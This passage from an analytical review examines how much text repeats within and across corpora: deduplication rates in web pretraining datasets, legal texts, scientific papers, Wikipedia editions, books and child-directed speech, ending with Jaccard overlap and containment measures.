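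The distribution implies that keeping one copy of each sentence would remove at least 41% of the corpus, but when the team kept one copy of each repeated piece in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, in the same study, they removed only 21% of the tokens. The 41% comes from removing at least half the text in the band with two to four copies, four fifths of the text in the next band and 95% of the text in the top one. The team does not discuss the gap or name the corpus behind the distribution, which may not be FineWeb-Edu. In the removal run, they also joined pieces under 32 characters to the text that followed, which hides some repeats, and they may not have done this for the distribution. The 57.1% is good evidence that a lot of repetition survives document filtering, but it does not reliably show how much text a corpus builder could delete.

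### Copies of the same page from many crawls

The sentence counts leave out most of the web's repetition because Wang and colleagues had already removed near-duplicate documents. That step, which used a similarity threshold of 0.7 on five-word shingles across the whole corpus, cut FineWeb-Edu by 84%, from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion.

FineWeb-Edu, which Wang's team calls undeduplicated, is a selection from FineWeb, whose developers had already removed near-duplicates within each Common Crawl crawl. They kept duplicates across crawls because their models performed worse when they deduplicated the whole corpus. FineWeb can therefore contain a copy of an unchanged page from every crawl that visited it. FineWeb-Edu had 6.2 tokens for every one left after the team's deduplication, so a typical passage had probably appeared in several crawls. Wang's team does not say which release of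 FineWeb-Edu it used, and a release that covered fewer crawls would presumably have shrunk less.

This also shows how much the sentence figures depend on filtering documents first. Suppose filtering shrinks a corpus by 84%, and sentences that occur only once then make up 42.9% of the text. If every deleted document was an exact copy of one that stayed, those sentences made up only about 7% of the text before filtering.

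Other corpora that pool many crawls shrink by similar amounts when deduplicated. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a collection of German academic web pages that began with 1.88 billion captures. Removing pages with no usable text or with 300 characters or fewer left 786 million documents. Only 111 million of these texts were distinct, so 86% were surplus copies, even though the matching was strict and used no normalisation. Single crawls also contain copies. In 31% of the cases where a crawl contained a given text, it had captured that text more than once, either by fetching the same page again or by finding the text at another address.

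*CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a method for choosing web pages for pretraining, reports a smaller reduction. Removing near-duplicates with MinHash cut 23.29 billion documents to 7.97 billion. A second pass, which compared documents by meaning, removed 19.4% of the remainder and left 6.42 billion.

| Corpus | What the builders removed | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RefinedGAW* | Identical documents, all crawls | 786 million documents | 111 million | 86% |
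| FineWeb-Edu (Wang and colleagues) | Near-duplicate documents, all crawls | 6.28 trillion tokens | 1.01 trillion | 84% |
| *Olmo 3* | Identical documents (all crawls), near-duplicates and repeated passages | 38.7 billion documents | 9.7 billion | 75% |
| *CuraWeb* | Near-duplicate documents | 23.29 billion documents | 7.97 billion | 66% |
| *K2-V2* | Identical documents | 48.83 billion documents | 40.21 billion | 18% |

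The *K2-V2* figure looks low for a corpus drawn from 99 crawls, probably because of how the developers searched for duplicates. They used a Bloom filter sized for a billion documents at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A single filter of that size would have filled up early in a pass over all 40 billion distinct documents and marked nearly everything after that as a duplicate. They call the step "local", so they presumably ran a separate filter on each part of the corpus and missed copies in different parts. The finished web portion has 6.4 billion documents, which suggests that their later search for near-duplicates across the whole corpus removed more than 80% of what was left.

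The dataset builders in the table who looked for copies across all their crawls removed at least three quarters of their documents or tokens. Much of what they removed was the same pages crawled again, rather than text that people had copied from each other.

### Lee's counts for C4, RealNews, LM1B and Wiki-40B

In 2021, Lee and colleagues applied their two rules, one for near-duplicate examples and one for identical 50-token passages, to the training portions of four English datasets. An example is a page, an article or a single sentence, depending on the dataset.

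| Dataset | Kind of text | Size in tokens | Examples with a near-duplicate | Tokens in repeated 50-token passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web pages | 177.3 billion | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | News articles | 24.7 billion | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | Single sentences from news commentary | 1.0 billion | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | English Wikipedia | 2.25 billion | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The passage rule gives the higher figure for three of the datasets because their examples are long, averaging about 490 to 790 tokens, and can share a paragraph without being near-duplicates. The passage figure is seven times the near-duplicate figure for Wikipedia, the widest gap, and 1.4 times for RealNews, the narrowest. This suggests most repetition comes from whole articles in RealNews and from passages inside otherwise different articles in Wikipedia.

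The order is reversed for LM1B because its examples are single sentences, and nine in ten are too short for the passage rule to match. The 0.76% therefore reflects the length of the sentences more than how often they repeat.

The C4 figures are much lower than the 57.1% for Wang's corpus, partly because C4's builders used a single crawl, from April 2019, excluded repeated web addresses, and hashed every paragraph to delete repeated ones. The share also depends heavily on the minimum match length a researcher sets. By Lee's count, matches shorter than 10 tokens account for 90% of tokens. The C4 figures are also a little uncertain. According to the paper's table of dataset sizes, near-duplicate removal cut C4's examples by 3.9%, which is more than the 3.04% that had a near-duplicate, and Lee's team do not explain the difference.

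The paragraph hashing missed the 61-word wedding passage that occurs 61,036 times in C4, probably because the passage starts in the middle of a sentence, with a lower-case "by". The words before it presumably varied from page to page, so the paragraphs had different hashes. A sentence count would miss the first 24 words for the same reason but find the other 37, which form a complete sentence. The passage makes up only about 0.002% of the corpus. C4 also contains 40,340 copies of a badly written message about downloading a wallpaper and 5,900 copies of an instruction for posting a broken device to a repair shop, both from similar sites.

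As with Wang's sentences, many near-duplicates in C4 are in small clusters, while a few clusters are huge. About 1.8 million clusters are pairs, and they contain roughly a third of the pages that have a near-duplicate. Another 280 clusters have more than 5,000 pages each and together hold at least 15% of the near-duplicate pages. The largest has 250,933 pages. Sites that sell many similar products are prominent among those where every page has a near-duplicate, because their pages share a template and differ in little more than the product.

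### Identical documents and common strings

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counts documents whose entire text is identical to another document's. Readers can use its figures to calculate the share of documents that have a copy and the share that a corpus builder would remove by keeping one copy of each text.

| Corpus | Kind of text | Documents | With an exact copy | Removed if one copy stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
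| The Pile | Mixed sources | 211 million | 66% | 35% |
| LAION-2B-en | Image captions | 2.3 billion | 54% | 39% |
| RedPajama | Mixed, mostly web | 930 million | 49% | 26% |
| OSCAR | Web pages | 432 million | 38% | 34% |
| S2ORC | Scientific papers | 11 million | 33% | 17% |
| C4 | Web pages | 365 million | 0% | 0% |

These figures mostly reflect how thoroughly each corpus's builders removed copies. C4 has no identical documents because its builders deleted them, but Lee's search still identified 3% of its pages as near-duplicates. The English part of mC4, a much larger web corpus, has only 48,255 duplicated documents among 3.9 billion. Cleaning also explains why the share of documents with a copy falls from 33% in S2ORC, a collection of scientific papers, to 0.4% in peS2o, a filtered version of it.

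A duplicated text appears about eight times on average in OSCAR and twice in RedPajama. The 38% of OSCAR's documents that have a copy therefore come from only 7% of its distinct texts. The five most common texts in OSCAR are a forum's registration notice, two warnings that the reader's browser has JavaScript turned off, a cookie notice and an answer about whether registration is necessary. Together they account for 5.1 million documents, only 3% of the duplicated ones. RedPajama's most common document is an almost empty record for a plant name, with 213,922 copies.

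LAION-2B-en has a high duplication rate, 54%, because captions are short, with a median of 10 tokens. The most common caption, "Front Cover", appears more than a million times. Different people or programs probably wrote many of these captions independently, so the rate is a poor measure of copying.

The most common ten-word strings are of limited use because the count treats punctuation marks as words. In C4, ten question marks in a row occur nine million times, ten full stops 7.2 million times and ten hyphens 4.4 million times. These totals overstate the number of separate runs, since a row of 100 question marks contains 91 overlapping strings of ten. Common strings that contain words often come from blog software. C4 has part of a line inviting readers to follow the responses to a post, and OSCAR has part of a comment form with a logout link. In the scientific corpora, common strings include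 runs of bracketed reference numbers. Counting sentences or long passages, and excluding strings with no letters, would be a better way to find boilerplate.

### News

News articles repeat more than general web pages under both of Lee's rules. The repetition rate was probably higher in the news pages Common Crawl collected, because RealNews's builders had already removed articles that repeated another article's URL or first 100 characters.

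Syndication accounts for only part of the repetition in news text. Content aggregators are common on Lee and colleagues' list of the news sites with the highest shares of near-duplicates. One product-review site had 73,403 articles in the dataset, 92% of them near-duplicates of others. But more than half the addresses on the list look like second versions of a publisher's own site, with prefixes such as "amp", "dev", "ftp" and "cdn". A publisher that puts a story on its main site, mobile site and test server creates three copies by itself. A researcher measuring how much newspapers borrow from each other should therefore merge such addresses first.

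The rate also differs greatly between collections. Arakelyan and colleagues found that the same settings removed 22.4% of their Armenian news corpus and 0.9% of a Russian collection. The Armenian figure is not directly comparable to the 13.63% for RealNews, because it counts only the documents removed, while Lee's team counted every article with a match, including those that were kept. According to the sizes Lee's team report, near-duplicate removal cut RealNews from 31.16 million articles to 28.39 million, a drop of 8.9%. The share removed from the Armenian corpus was about two and a half times as large, although its lower similarity threshold explains some of the difference.

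### Web text in other languages

Differences in repetition between languages can depend more on how a corpus was built than on how its articles were written. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million articles from state media. Keeping only the latest version of each web address reduced the English part from 79 million articles to 21 million (73%), but reduced the part in other languages only from 39 million to 37 million (5%).

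The English articles come from FineWeb, which keeps copies from different crawls. The articles in other languages presumably come from FineWeb2, which covers every language except English, and *FineWeb2* describes removing near-duplicates across all crawls within each language. If so, FineWeb2 had already removed most of the repeats in the other languages before the researchers counted, and the figures are not evidence that English-language state media repeat themselves more. The researchers note that state media pages change less over time than most web pages, which helps explain why the English articles had almost four copies each.

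*SomaliWeb v1* (2026) compares three sources in a single language with a single rule. The developers converted each document to lower case, collapsed the spaces and looked for identical texts. They found these shares of duplicates:

- 17.27% of the 966,507 documents in HPLT v2, a multilingual web collection
- 5.49% of the 396,524 documents in CC100, another web collection
- 0.16% of the 9,021 articles in Somali Wikipedia

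The CCNet system used to build CC100 removes repeated paragraphs, which probably explains much of the gap between the two web collections. Wikipedia's low share fits its editors' habit of writing one article per subject, though its small size would also lower the figure.

For many smaller languages, web text varies too little for the percentage of repeated sentences to mean much. *FineWeb2* covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. A count of repeated sentences in such a corpus would largely measure how many sites carry the same translation of scripture. In languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese and Thai, near-duplicate figures also depend on the program that splits the text into words, because different splits produce different five-word shingles.

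### Pages written by language models

There is little evidence yet on whether text from language models has changed these rates. Lee's web and news datasets predate chatbots, and Wang and colleagues do not separate pages by date or by whether a person wrote them.

Machines already produced a lot of repeated text before then, including the template pages that Lee and colleagues found in C4. Scripts can also produce similar pages that exact-match counts miss. In C4, *What's In My Big Data?* found a group of pages from a phone-number lookup site, each with a different number, and large collections of pages that rearrange the same keywords, probably to attract search engines.

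Language models are likely to add more repetition that exact matching misses. A model that writes a hundred articles on removing a wine stain will usually word each one differently, so the articles will share advice but few whole sentences. Comparing documents by meaning would catch more of them. The 19.4% that this step removed from the *CuraWeb* corpus after MinHash may include such articles, but people also rewrite each other's articles, and the figure does not separate machine-written versions from human ones. It may also include pages that merely cover the same subject, which programs that compare texts by meaning often mistake for duplicates.

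A fair test of whether language models have made the web more repetitive would take equal samples of pages from a 2019 crawl and a 2026 crawl, clean them in the same way, and count exact repeats, near-duplicates and sentences with the same meaning. If language models have had this effect, sentences with the same meaning should increase more than exact repeats. Both samples would also need the same mix of sites, because a crawl with more shops or fewer forums would change the figures regardless of language models.

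## How much repeats in encyclopaedias, law, science, books and speech

Luís and colleagues found that recurring sentences are about ten times as common in European Union law as in Wikipedia. They counted sentences in four English sources, including the arXiv papers described earlier, and two Portuguese ones, using the same sentence splitter and exact-matching rule for all six. The counts below cover matches within each source.

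Only the conversion to plain text varied between sources. EU law came as web pages from EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, with layout tags that mark where one piece of text ends. Wikipedia came as database dumps, which the team found easy to split into sentences. The arXiv papers came as PDFs, which produced many broken sentences. The books came as plain text from sites such as Project Gutenberg and Smashwords, which sells self-published e-books. This source also includes old American newspapers.

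| Source | Characters (billions) | Sentences, S (millions) | Recurring share | Surplus share | Repeated-occurrence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 14.1 | 130.1 | 2.12% | 12.1% | 13.9% |
| Books and newspapers | 19.9 | 234.0 | 2.65% | 11.7% | 14.1% |
| arXiv papers | 80.4 | 762.0 | 3.39% | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| EU law in English | 8.6 | 24.1 | 21.10% | 66.4% | 73.5% |
| Portuguese Wikipedia | 1.9 | 16.6 | 1.73% | 10.8% | 12.3% |
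| EU law in Portuguese | 8.9 | 34.3 | 22.86% | 73.6% | 79.6% |

The paper reports the recurring share, and the other two shares can be calculated from its counts. It also reports that distinct sentences make up 85.29% of English Wikipedia's sentences, which must be an error, because 114.4 million out of 130.1 million is 87.94%.

Books have a higher recurring share than Wikipedia but a slightly lower surplus share, because their recurring sentences have fewer copies on average, about 6.0 compared with 7.5 in Wikipedia. The average is 10.3 in English-language EU law and 11.8 in arXiv papers. Law has by far the highest value for all three shares.

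### How the recurring share grows with the corpus

A larger collection gives each sentence more chances to recur, so part of the difference between sources could come from their sizes. We can check this with the arXiv papers, because Luís and colleagues ran their counts on the papers from 2020 alone and then added one earlier year at a time. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how many percentage points the share would gain over a tenfold increase in text if it kept rising at that step's rate.

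| Papers from | Characters (billions) | Distinct sentences (millions) | Recurring share | Points gained per tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.1 | 72.0 | 2.97% | – |
| 2019–2020 | 18.5 | 130.8 | 3.15% | 0.67 |
| 2018–2020 | 26.0 | 182.6 | 3.23% | 0.58 |
| 2017–2020 | 32.5 | 227.7 | 3.27% | 0.42 |
| 2016–2020 | 38.4 | 268.9 | 3.29% | 0.28 |
| 2008–2021 | 80.4 | 557.3 | 3.39% | 0.32 |

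One year of arXiv papers has a higher recurring share than English Wikipedia, although Wikipedia has 40% more text. Two years of papers also have a higher share than the books, with slightly less text. EU law has the least text of the four English sources and by far the highest share. Size therefore does not explain how the English sources rank, though it may explain why Portuguese Wikipedia, with about a seventh as much text, has a lower share than English Wikipedia.

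The share rises slowly because most sentences in each added batch of papers are new. From the 2020 papers to the full archive, the number of recurring sentences grew 8.8 times and the number of distinct sentences 7.7 times, so their ratio rose only slightly.

Luís and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to the first five rows. Their projections imply roughly this formula, where x is the number of characters:

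recurring share (%) = 0.565 × log10(x) − 2.67

The curve predicted 3.49% for the full archive, and the team observed 3.39%. This close match is weak evidence for the curve, because the share was not expected to change much. Between 38 billion and 80 billion characters, the curve rises by 0.18 points, while the observed share rose by only 0.10.

Projecting the curve much further is unsafe. It assumes that every tenfold increase in text adds the same 0.565 points, but the observed gain fell to about half of that. At the pace of the last step, the share would reach 5% at about 8 quadrillion characters, some 200 times the 38 trillion that the team projected. The good fit (R² = 0.985) is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only five points, each of which contains all the papers in the one before. Adding years also changes the mix of papers as well as the amount of text, and authors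 probably reuse their recent wording more than their old wording. Counting repeats in random samples of the whole archive would separate the effect of the amount of text from that of the mix.

Small changes in the data also have enormous effects on distant projections. The curve reaches 25% at about 10^49 characters, but a second curve, fitted only to the sentences in the same papers that passed the team's grammar checker, reaches 25% at about 2 × 10^29. Any logarithmic curve also eventually passes 100%, which is impossible for a share. Luís and colleagues warn readers not to take their long-range projections very seriously.

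### Law

EU acts repeat each other because their drafters follow standard wording. Almost every act needs a sentence saying when it enters into force, and regulations end with a standard statement that they are binding in their entirety. Amending acts contain many instructions that some article "is replaced by the following", and these recur because the range of article numbers is limited. The layout tags in the EUR-Lex pages also force breaks between blocks of text, so headings like "Article 1", which appear in nearly every act, probably count as sentences.

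Much of this repeated text is short, so the length-weighted share for EU law is probably well below 73.5%. Sentences in the English collection average 357 characters, compared with 106 for arXiv. Legal sentences often run through several numbered points, and the splitter may also have treated some tables as single sentences.

Sentence splitting can affect measured repetition. The Portuguese and English versions contain nearly the same number of documents and characters, but the Portuguese one has 34.3 million sentences and the English one 24.1 million, evidently because the program cut the Portuguese text into shorter pieces. Of the 10.2 million additional sentences, 9.2 million are surplus copies, and the Portuguese version's repeated-occurrence share is six percentage points higher. A difference of that size between two legal collections may therefore reflect only where the sentences were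 cut.

Luís and colleagues also do not say whether they excluded EUR-Lex's consolidated versions, which reprint an act with its amendments worked in. Their 17,190 English documents average about 500,000 characters, the length of a novel, so they are not a typical sample of short regulations. If the collection includes several consolidated versions of the same acts, the 73.5% partly reflects how often the EU amends its laws.

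A national code repeats itself less because it collects the rules in force in one place. Coupette, Singh and Spamann (2021), in *Simplify Your Law*, measured repetition in the United States Code, which arranges federal statutes by subject into Titles. They looked for repeated phrases instead of repeated sentences. Their program, DUPEX, asks whether replacing a phrase with a short symbol would let someone transmit the whole text in fewer bits, after paying for a list that explains the symbols:

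1. It replaces details such as dates, sums of money and cross-references with placeholders.
2. It counts all pairs of neighbouring words and picks the pair with the highest product of length and frequency.
3. It replaces that pair with a symbol and keeps the change only if the text and the list together become shorter.
4. It treats the symbol as a single word and repeats the process, so phrases grow longer from round to round.

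This avoids having to choose a minimum length or number of copies. A long phrase can make the list with far fewer copies than a short one.

*Law Smells* (2021), which borrows the idea of "code smells" from software engineering to find badly drafted law, applied DUPEX to every annual version of the Code from 1998 to 2019. Most Titles shrank by 15% to 25%. In the 2019 version, the tax code shrank by about 30% and Title 36, on patriotic organisations, by almost 40%. Title 36 contains the charters of many similar bodies, and a 60-word passage about the records a corporation must keep appears there 42 times. The most common phrases elsewhere are shorter, such as the definition pattern "the term … means", which occurs 4,438 times in the Title on public health and welfare.

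These percentages are not comparable with the shares for EU law. A phrase can recur thousands of times in sentences that each occur only once, which increases the compression but not the count of repeated sentences. Replacing a phrase with a symbol also saves only part of its length. And DUPEX processed each Title separately, so it saved nothing on a phrase that appears once in each of fifty Titles.

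Exact matching also easily misses repetition in statutes. Three consecutive paragraphs of the federal law on securities dealers prohibit nearly the same fraud. Two of them refer to dealers who "induce or attempt to induce" a sale, and the third has "induce or to attempt to induce". Coupette and colleagues think the extra "to" was an accident, but it stops a longer phrase from matching.

Legislatures also reuse text in proposed laws. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) compared subsections from different bills and found standard passages under 12 subsection titles that make bills with unrelated policies look related. The researchers had people label these passages so they could be filtered out.

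There is less evidence on contracts. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) cites an estimate by the legal scholar John Coates that about half the text of the provisions in international company acquisitions changes little or not at all from deal to deal. Even standard clauses vary in wording, though. In sample clauses from *CLAUSEREC* (2021), a system that suggests clauses to people drafting contracts, one agreement "constitutes the entire agreement of the signing parties" and another "constitutes the entire understanding between the parties". These clauses serve the same purpose, but exact hashing would not match them. A near-duplicate search over contracts would probably find much more repetition than an exact one, but a fair comparison would need both run on the same collection.

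Courts repeat themselves mainly by using stock formulas and restating earlier rulings. Turkey's Supreme Court of Appeals uses stock formulas heavily. *HUKUKBERT* (2026), which describes a language model for Turkish law, reports removing nearly 2 million of the court's decisions after a search for documents with a similarity of at least 0.90. Only almost word-for-word copies are likely to match at that threshold, so many of these rulings probably differ in little more than case details.

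When the Court of Justice of the European Union cites a paragraph from one of its earlier judgments, the citing paragraph is usually a direct quotation or close paraphrase, according to *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025). Frequently cited paragraphs therefore have many near-copies in later judgments. In *Text Reuse in Judicial Decision-Making*, Ovadek looks for such reuse by comparing sentence embeddings across all the court's decisions from 1952 to 2021. The study also tries to separate boilerplate from reused legal reasoning, which a plain sentence count cannot do. A corpus builder might well want to delete the boilerplate and keep the reasoning.

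Courts also repeat rulings without citing them. China's Supreme People's Court publishes "guiding cases" for lower courts to follow. Chen, Li and colleagues found that, of the local judgments that could have applied Guiding Case 60, between 9.5% and 11.7% repeated its language without acknowledgement and between 3.4% and 14.6% cited it. For Guiding Case 24, unacknowledged reuse was four to six times as common as citation. Some judgments attributed the borrowed wording to a statute instead. Counting citations would therefore miss much of the repetition in Chinese judgments.

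*A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (Antoniou, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) covers about a million decisions that Greek public bodies published in 2021, such as spending approvals and appointments. The researchers asked language models to separate each decision into a reusable template and the content specific to that decision. To check the result, they took pairs of decisions that human annotators had judged to share a template, swapped the content between them, and measured how closely each rebuilt document matched its counterpart. With GPT-5, under 1% of the words were wrong. This close match is hard to interpret as a measure of repetition, because the test used only pairs already judged to share a template.

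That error rate proves little by itself, because a model that labelled every word as content would swap the entire documents and get a perfect score. The amount of text labelled as template matters too, and the paper reports 75.6% for GPT-5. It defines this figure as the template text the model found divided by all the text in the document, which would mean that three quarters of an average decision is boilerplate. But its discussion of the results describes the same figure as the share of the boilerplate that the model found, which would not show how much boilerplate there is. Even under the stated definition, the figure applies to 100 pairs chosen because they share a template, and it varies widely between documents. A broader check supports a more modest conclusion, since Antoniou and colleagues grouped the whole collection into between 5 and 100 clusters and found boilerplate in the most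 central decision of the vast majority of them.

### Scientific papers

The arXiv papers have twice the repeated-occurrence share of Wikipedia, and copying between papers is only part of the reason. Luís and colleagues processed whole PDFs, so their sentences include running titles, copyright notices and reference lists. A splitter that cuts at full stops turns an abbreviated journal name like "Phys. Rev. Lett." into fragments that recur in many bibliographies. This probably helps explain why the average recurring sentence in the arXiv collection has almost 12 copies.

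Citron and Ginsparg (2014), in *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus*, removed most of this material in order to measure copying. Ginsparg founded arXiv, and the study covers about 757,000 articles, nearly everything that authors had submitted between mid-1991 and mid-2012. The researchers deleted the reference lists and, where they could, text in quotation marks. They also left out papers from very large experimental collaborations, whose long author lists look like reused text. Then they made a set of fingerprints for each article:

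1. The program takes every run of seven words and computes its hash.
2. It slides a window of 12 words along the text. Each window contains six of the runs, and the program keeps only the one with the smallest hash. Neighbouring windows often keep the same run, which makes the database about 3.6 times smaller.
3. It discards any run that appears in articles by at least four groups of authors with no member in common. This removes another 4%.

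If two articles share 12 consecutive words, they share a whole window, and the program keeps the same hash from that window in both. It therefore always finds the match unless it discarded the run as common. It finds shared runs of seven to 11 words only some of the time. The average sentence in the collection has 20 words, so the method detects copying that covers about two thirds of a typical sentence, wherever it starts.

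Citron and Ginsparg discard common runs of words, including phrases that many researchers write independently, such as "the rest of this article is organized". A corpus builder counting repeated sentences would want to include these phrases, so their results understate total repetition. The arXiv counts by Luís and colleagues include them and therefore overstate copying.

The study divides overlaps between two articles into three groups:

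- Common author: the articles share at least one author.
- Cited: they share no author, but one cites the other.
- Uncited: they have neither an author nor a citation in common.

Repeated passages in scientific papers mostly come from authors reusing their own text. Overlaps between articles with a common author were about ten times as frequent as cited overlaps and a hundred times as frequent as uncited ones. About 100,000 pairs with a common author shared at least 100 fingerprints, or roughly 35 sentences, and about 3,000 pairs shared at least 1,000. Only ten uncited pairs shared at least 500.

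About 2% of the articles had at least half their fingerprints in some other article. The rate was 7% among articles that described themselves as reviews, theses, conference proceedings or similar, and under 0.6% among the rest, so about three quarters of the heavily reused articles were in the first group. Physics students, for example, often put their published papers into their theses unchanged, and a short version of a paper may become part of a longer one. Tools that compare whole documents miss many of these cases, because a thesis that contains three papers is not very similar to any one of them.

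ArXiv has used the method since June 2011 to add a public note to new submissions that overlap heavily with earlier ones. By 2014, it was marking about 250 submissions a month, just over 3% of the total. ArXiv sets the threshold well above the normal level of overlap and exempts accepted practices such as theses, so the 3% covers only unusual cases and is not an estimate of how much scientific text repeats.

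### Wikipedia and other encyclopaedias

Most of the exact repeats in English Wikipedia are probably short. Luís and colleagues found 15.7 million surplus copies, while Weissman's team, who ignored sentences under about 86 characters, found 1.1 million identical sentences in a collection of similar size. The difference is probably mostly headings, list entries and short formulaic sentences. For the same reason, Lee and colleagues found only 2.76% of Wikipedia's tokens in repeated 50-token passages.

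Articles about places and athletes are a common source of near-duplicates, because editors and programs can generate thousands of them from a database. An article on a minor footballer often begins by giving his nationality, position and club in a fixed order. Exact matching misses most of these sentences because the names differ, but it catches some in which the details that vary have few possible values. For example, many articles on American towns contain a sentence from census data giving the number of males per 100 females. There are far more towns than plausible ratios, so many towns have identical sentences.

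Templates can dominate smaller Wikipedia editions. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (Škorić and Palma, 2026) searched for templated articles in April 2026 copies of seven South Slavic Wikipedias. It replaced digits with placeholders and compared the first 500 tokens of articles in the same category, using three-word shingles and MinHash. Each article's score was the average of its three highest similarities, ignoring any below 0.5, so an article needed several close matches to score highly. The paper then sorted the scores, found the point where the curve bends most sharply, and deleted every article above that point.

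| Wikipedia edition | Articles before | Articles removed | Words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 528,932 | 57.6% | 62.2% |
| Serbo-Croatian | 221,523 | 44.9% | 14.7% |
| Bosnian | 76,426 | 39.2% | 18.5% |
| Macedonian | 112,888 | 17.4% | 9.1% |
| Slovenian | 137,994 | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| Croatian | 151,761 | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| Bulgarian | 243,675 | 5.4% | 1.8% |

The largest edition lost the most, so a high article count doesn't mean the text is varied. In most editions, the deleted articles were short, averaging 86 words in Serbo-Croatian against 409 for those that stayed. But in Serbian, the deleted articles averaged 725 words, longer than those that stayed, possibly because the program turned tables into plain text, which would make an article built around census tables look long.

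These are shares of whole articles, and a deleted article may contain some original sentences. The percentages are also not strictly comparable, because each edition has its own cut-off. Škorić and Palma have some evidence that they removed the right material. They compared the frequencies of the 100 most common tokens with those in a general corpus of Serbian, and the distance fell from 0.72 to 0.27 after filtering.

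English Wikipedia's recurring share of 2.12% is therefore a poor guide to other editions. The Portuguese share is similar, but the same exact-match count on Serbian Wikipedia could be much higher. It could also understate the repetition if Serbian templates differ mainly in names and numbers.

### Books and newspapers

Sentences in the books and newspapers that Luís and colleagues collected average 85 characters, the shortest average of their four English sources, and shorter sentences are more likely to repeat by chance. Novels contain a lot of brief dialogue, and any Project Gutenberg files that still had their standard preamble would add more copies. The source also combines several websites that offer the same out-of-copyright books, so some of its 14.1% repeated-occurrence share may come from different editions of one work.

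*Wieszcz-XIX*, a study of older Polish writing, searched 298,102 documents, including books and newspapers, for near-duplicates. It found 411 clusters and removed 418 documents, or 0.225% of the corpus by size. Typical cases were books that Google had scanned and uploaded three times, and newspaper issues that a digital library had catalogued under several identifiers. Of the 2,944 documents later set aside for testing, 180 (about 6%) had at least half their text somewhere in the training data. The first percentage measures size and the second counts documents, but they suggest that partial overlap, such as a story that also appears in an anthology, is much more common than complete duplication and harder to control.

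Religious and scholarly texts repeat passages by quoting earlier works. *Studying the History of the Arabic Language* (2018) searched a 1.5-billion-word collection of historical Arabic texts for runs of 20 words that occur at least 25 times. It found 230,530, which cover 28.5 million words, or 1.9% of the collection. The most frequent run occurs 4,495 times. Most of the repeated text comes from the Quran, major commentaries on it and historical works. After these runs were set aside, the program still found 76 million matching passages between pairs of texts, averaging 47 words. The threshold of 25 occurrences therefore captures the most often quoted passages but misses a much larger number of less common quotations.

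### Speech, and Pinker's claim about new sentences

Pinker claimed that virtually every sentence people say or understand is new, so conversation is the natural place to test the claim. Ring counted duplicates in eight English collections after lower-casing the text and removing punctuation.

| Collection | Sentences | Duplicates within the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Inaugural addresses of US presidents | 5,395 | 0.8% |
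| Brown corpus of American prose | 57,340 | 2.2% |
| State of the Union addresses | 17,930 | 3.9% |
| 18 books from Project Gutenberg | 98,552 | 6.7% |
| Web text | 25,733 | 7.1% |
| Film reviews | 71,532 | 8.9% |
| British National Corpus, writing and speech | 6,026,276 | 12.5% |
| CHILDES, talk with young children | 2,202,885 | 55.8% |

Ring describes the percentage as comparing the number of duplicates with the number of sentences, so it is a share of occurrences, though he does not say whether the first copy counts as a duplicate. A share of occurrences is the right measure for Pinker's claim, which is about each sentence a person utters. The recurring share counts each repeated sentence only once, so it would make the claim look stronger than it should.

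CHILDES is a large collection of recorded conversations with children who are learning to talk. Even within a single transcript, an average of 31.5% of sentences are duplicates. Ring attributes this to caregivers repeating themselves to help children learn. The sentences are also presumably very short, and a short sentence like "What's that?" would recur in any large collection of speech.

Differences in size make some of the other comparisons misleading. The British National Corpus and the Brown corpus both aim to represent a broad mixture of English, but the British corpus has 105 times as many sentences and nearly six times the duplicate rate. Part of the reason is probably its size, and part is probably that it includes transcribed speech, which the Brown corpus lacks. The rate for the books may also be unusual. Ring classes them all as novels, but they include three Shakespeare plays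 and the King James Bible, which repeats many set phrases.

A count like this can disprove Pinker's claim but cannot confirm it, because a sentence that occurs once among 5,395 in inaugural addresses may have occurred many times elsewhere. Every figure in the table is therefore a minimum for the share of sentences that are not new. For talk with young children, that minimum is over half, or close to it if Ring counted first copies as duplicates, so "virtually every" is wrong there. The claim is closer to true for edited prose. Most sentences in every written collection had no match, and some of the matches came from copying or faulty splitting rather than from people composing the same sentence twice. A fair summary of the evidence is that most written sentences of ordinary length are new, which is a weaker claim than Pinker's.

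Chomsky's argument still holds after the correction, because it requires only that people regularly produce and understand sentences they have never encountered. Even in CHILDES, hundreds of thousands of sentences have no match. Ring suggests that a high rate of new sentences would be a problem for the rival view that people learn language from experience using general mental abilities. But under that view, speakers could still build new sentences from memorised phrases and patterns, such as "Can you … for me?", and a count of whole sentences would record each result as new. Deciding between the theories would require evidence about those phrases and patterns.

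The table also has no collection made up only of adult conversation. Ring points out that people follow scripts in many everyday exchanges, such as greetings and purchases, which should make sentences repeat more often than in prose. Counting the spoken part of the British National Corpus separately from the written part would be an easy way to check.

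## Measuring how much two sources share

The shares in the previous section describe repetition within each source, but text can also repeat across sources. If a speech occurs once in a news archive and once in a book of speeches, a corpus builder will find the repeat only by comparing the two sources.

### Jaccard overlap and containment

A program can count shared sentences with the same hashes that it uses to count repeats:

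1. It prepares both sources in the same way, with one splitter and one normalisation rule.
2. It hashes every sentence and keeps each hash once. Each source becomes a set of distinct sentences, A or B.
3. It sorts both sets and reads through them side by side, counting the hashes that appear in both. This number is |A ∩ B|.
4. It divides that number by a total.

Jaccard overlap is Jaccard similarity computed on sentences instead of shingles, so its denominator is the number of distinct sentences in either source, |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|.

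Containment divides by the size of one source:

C(A in B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

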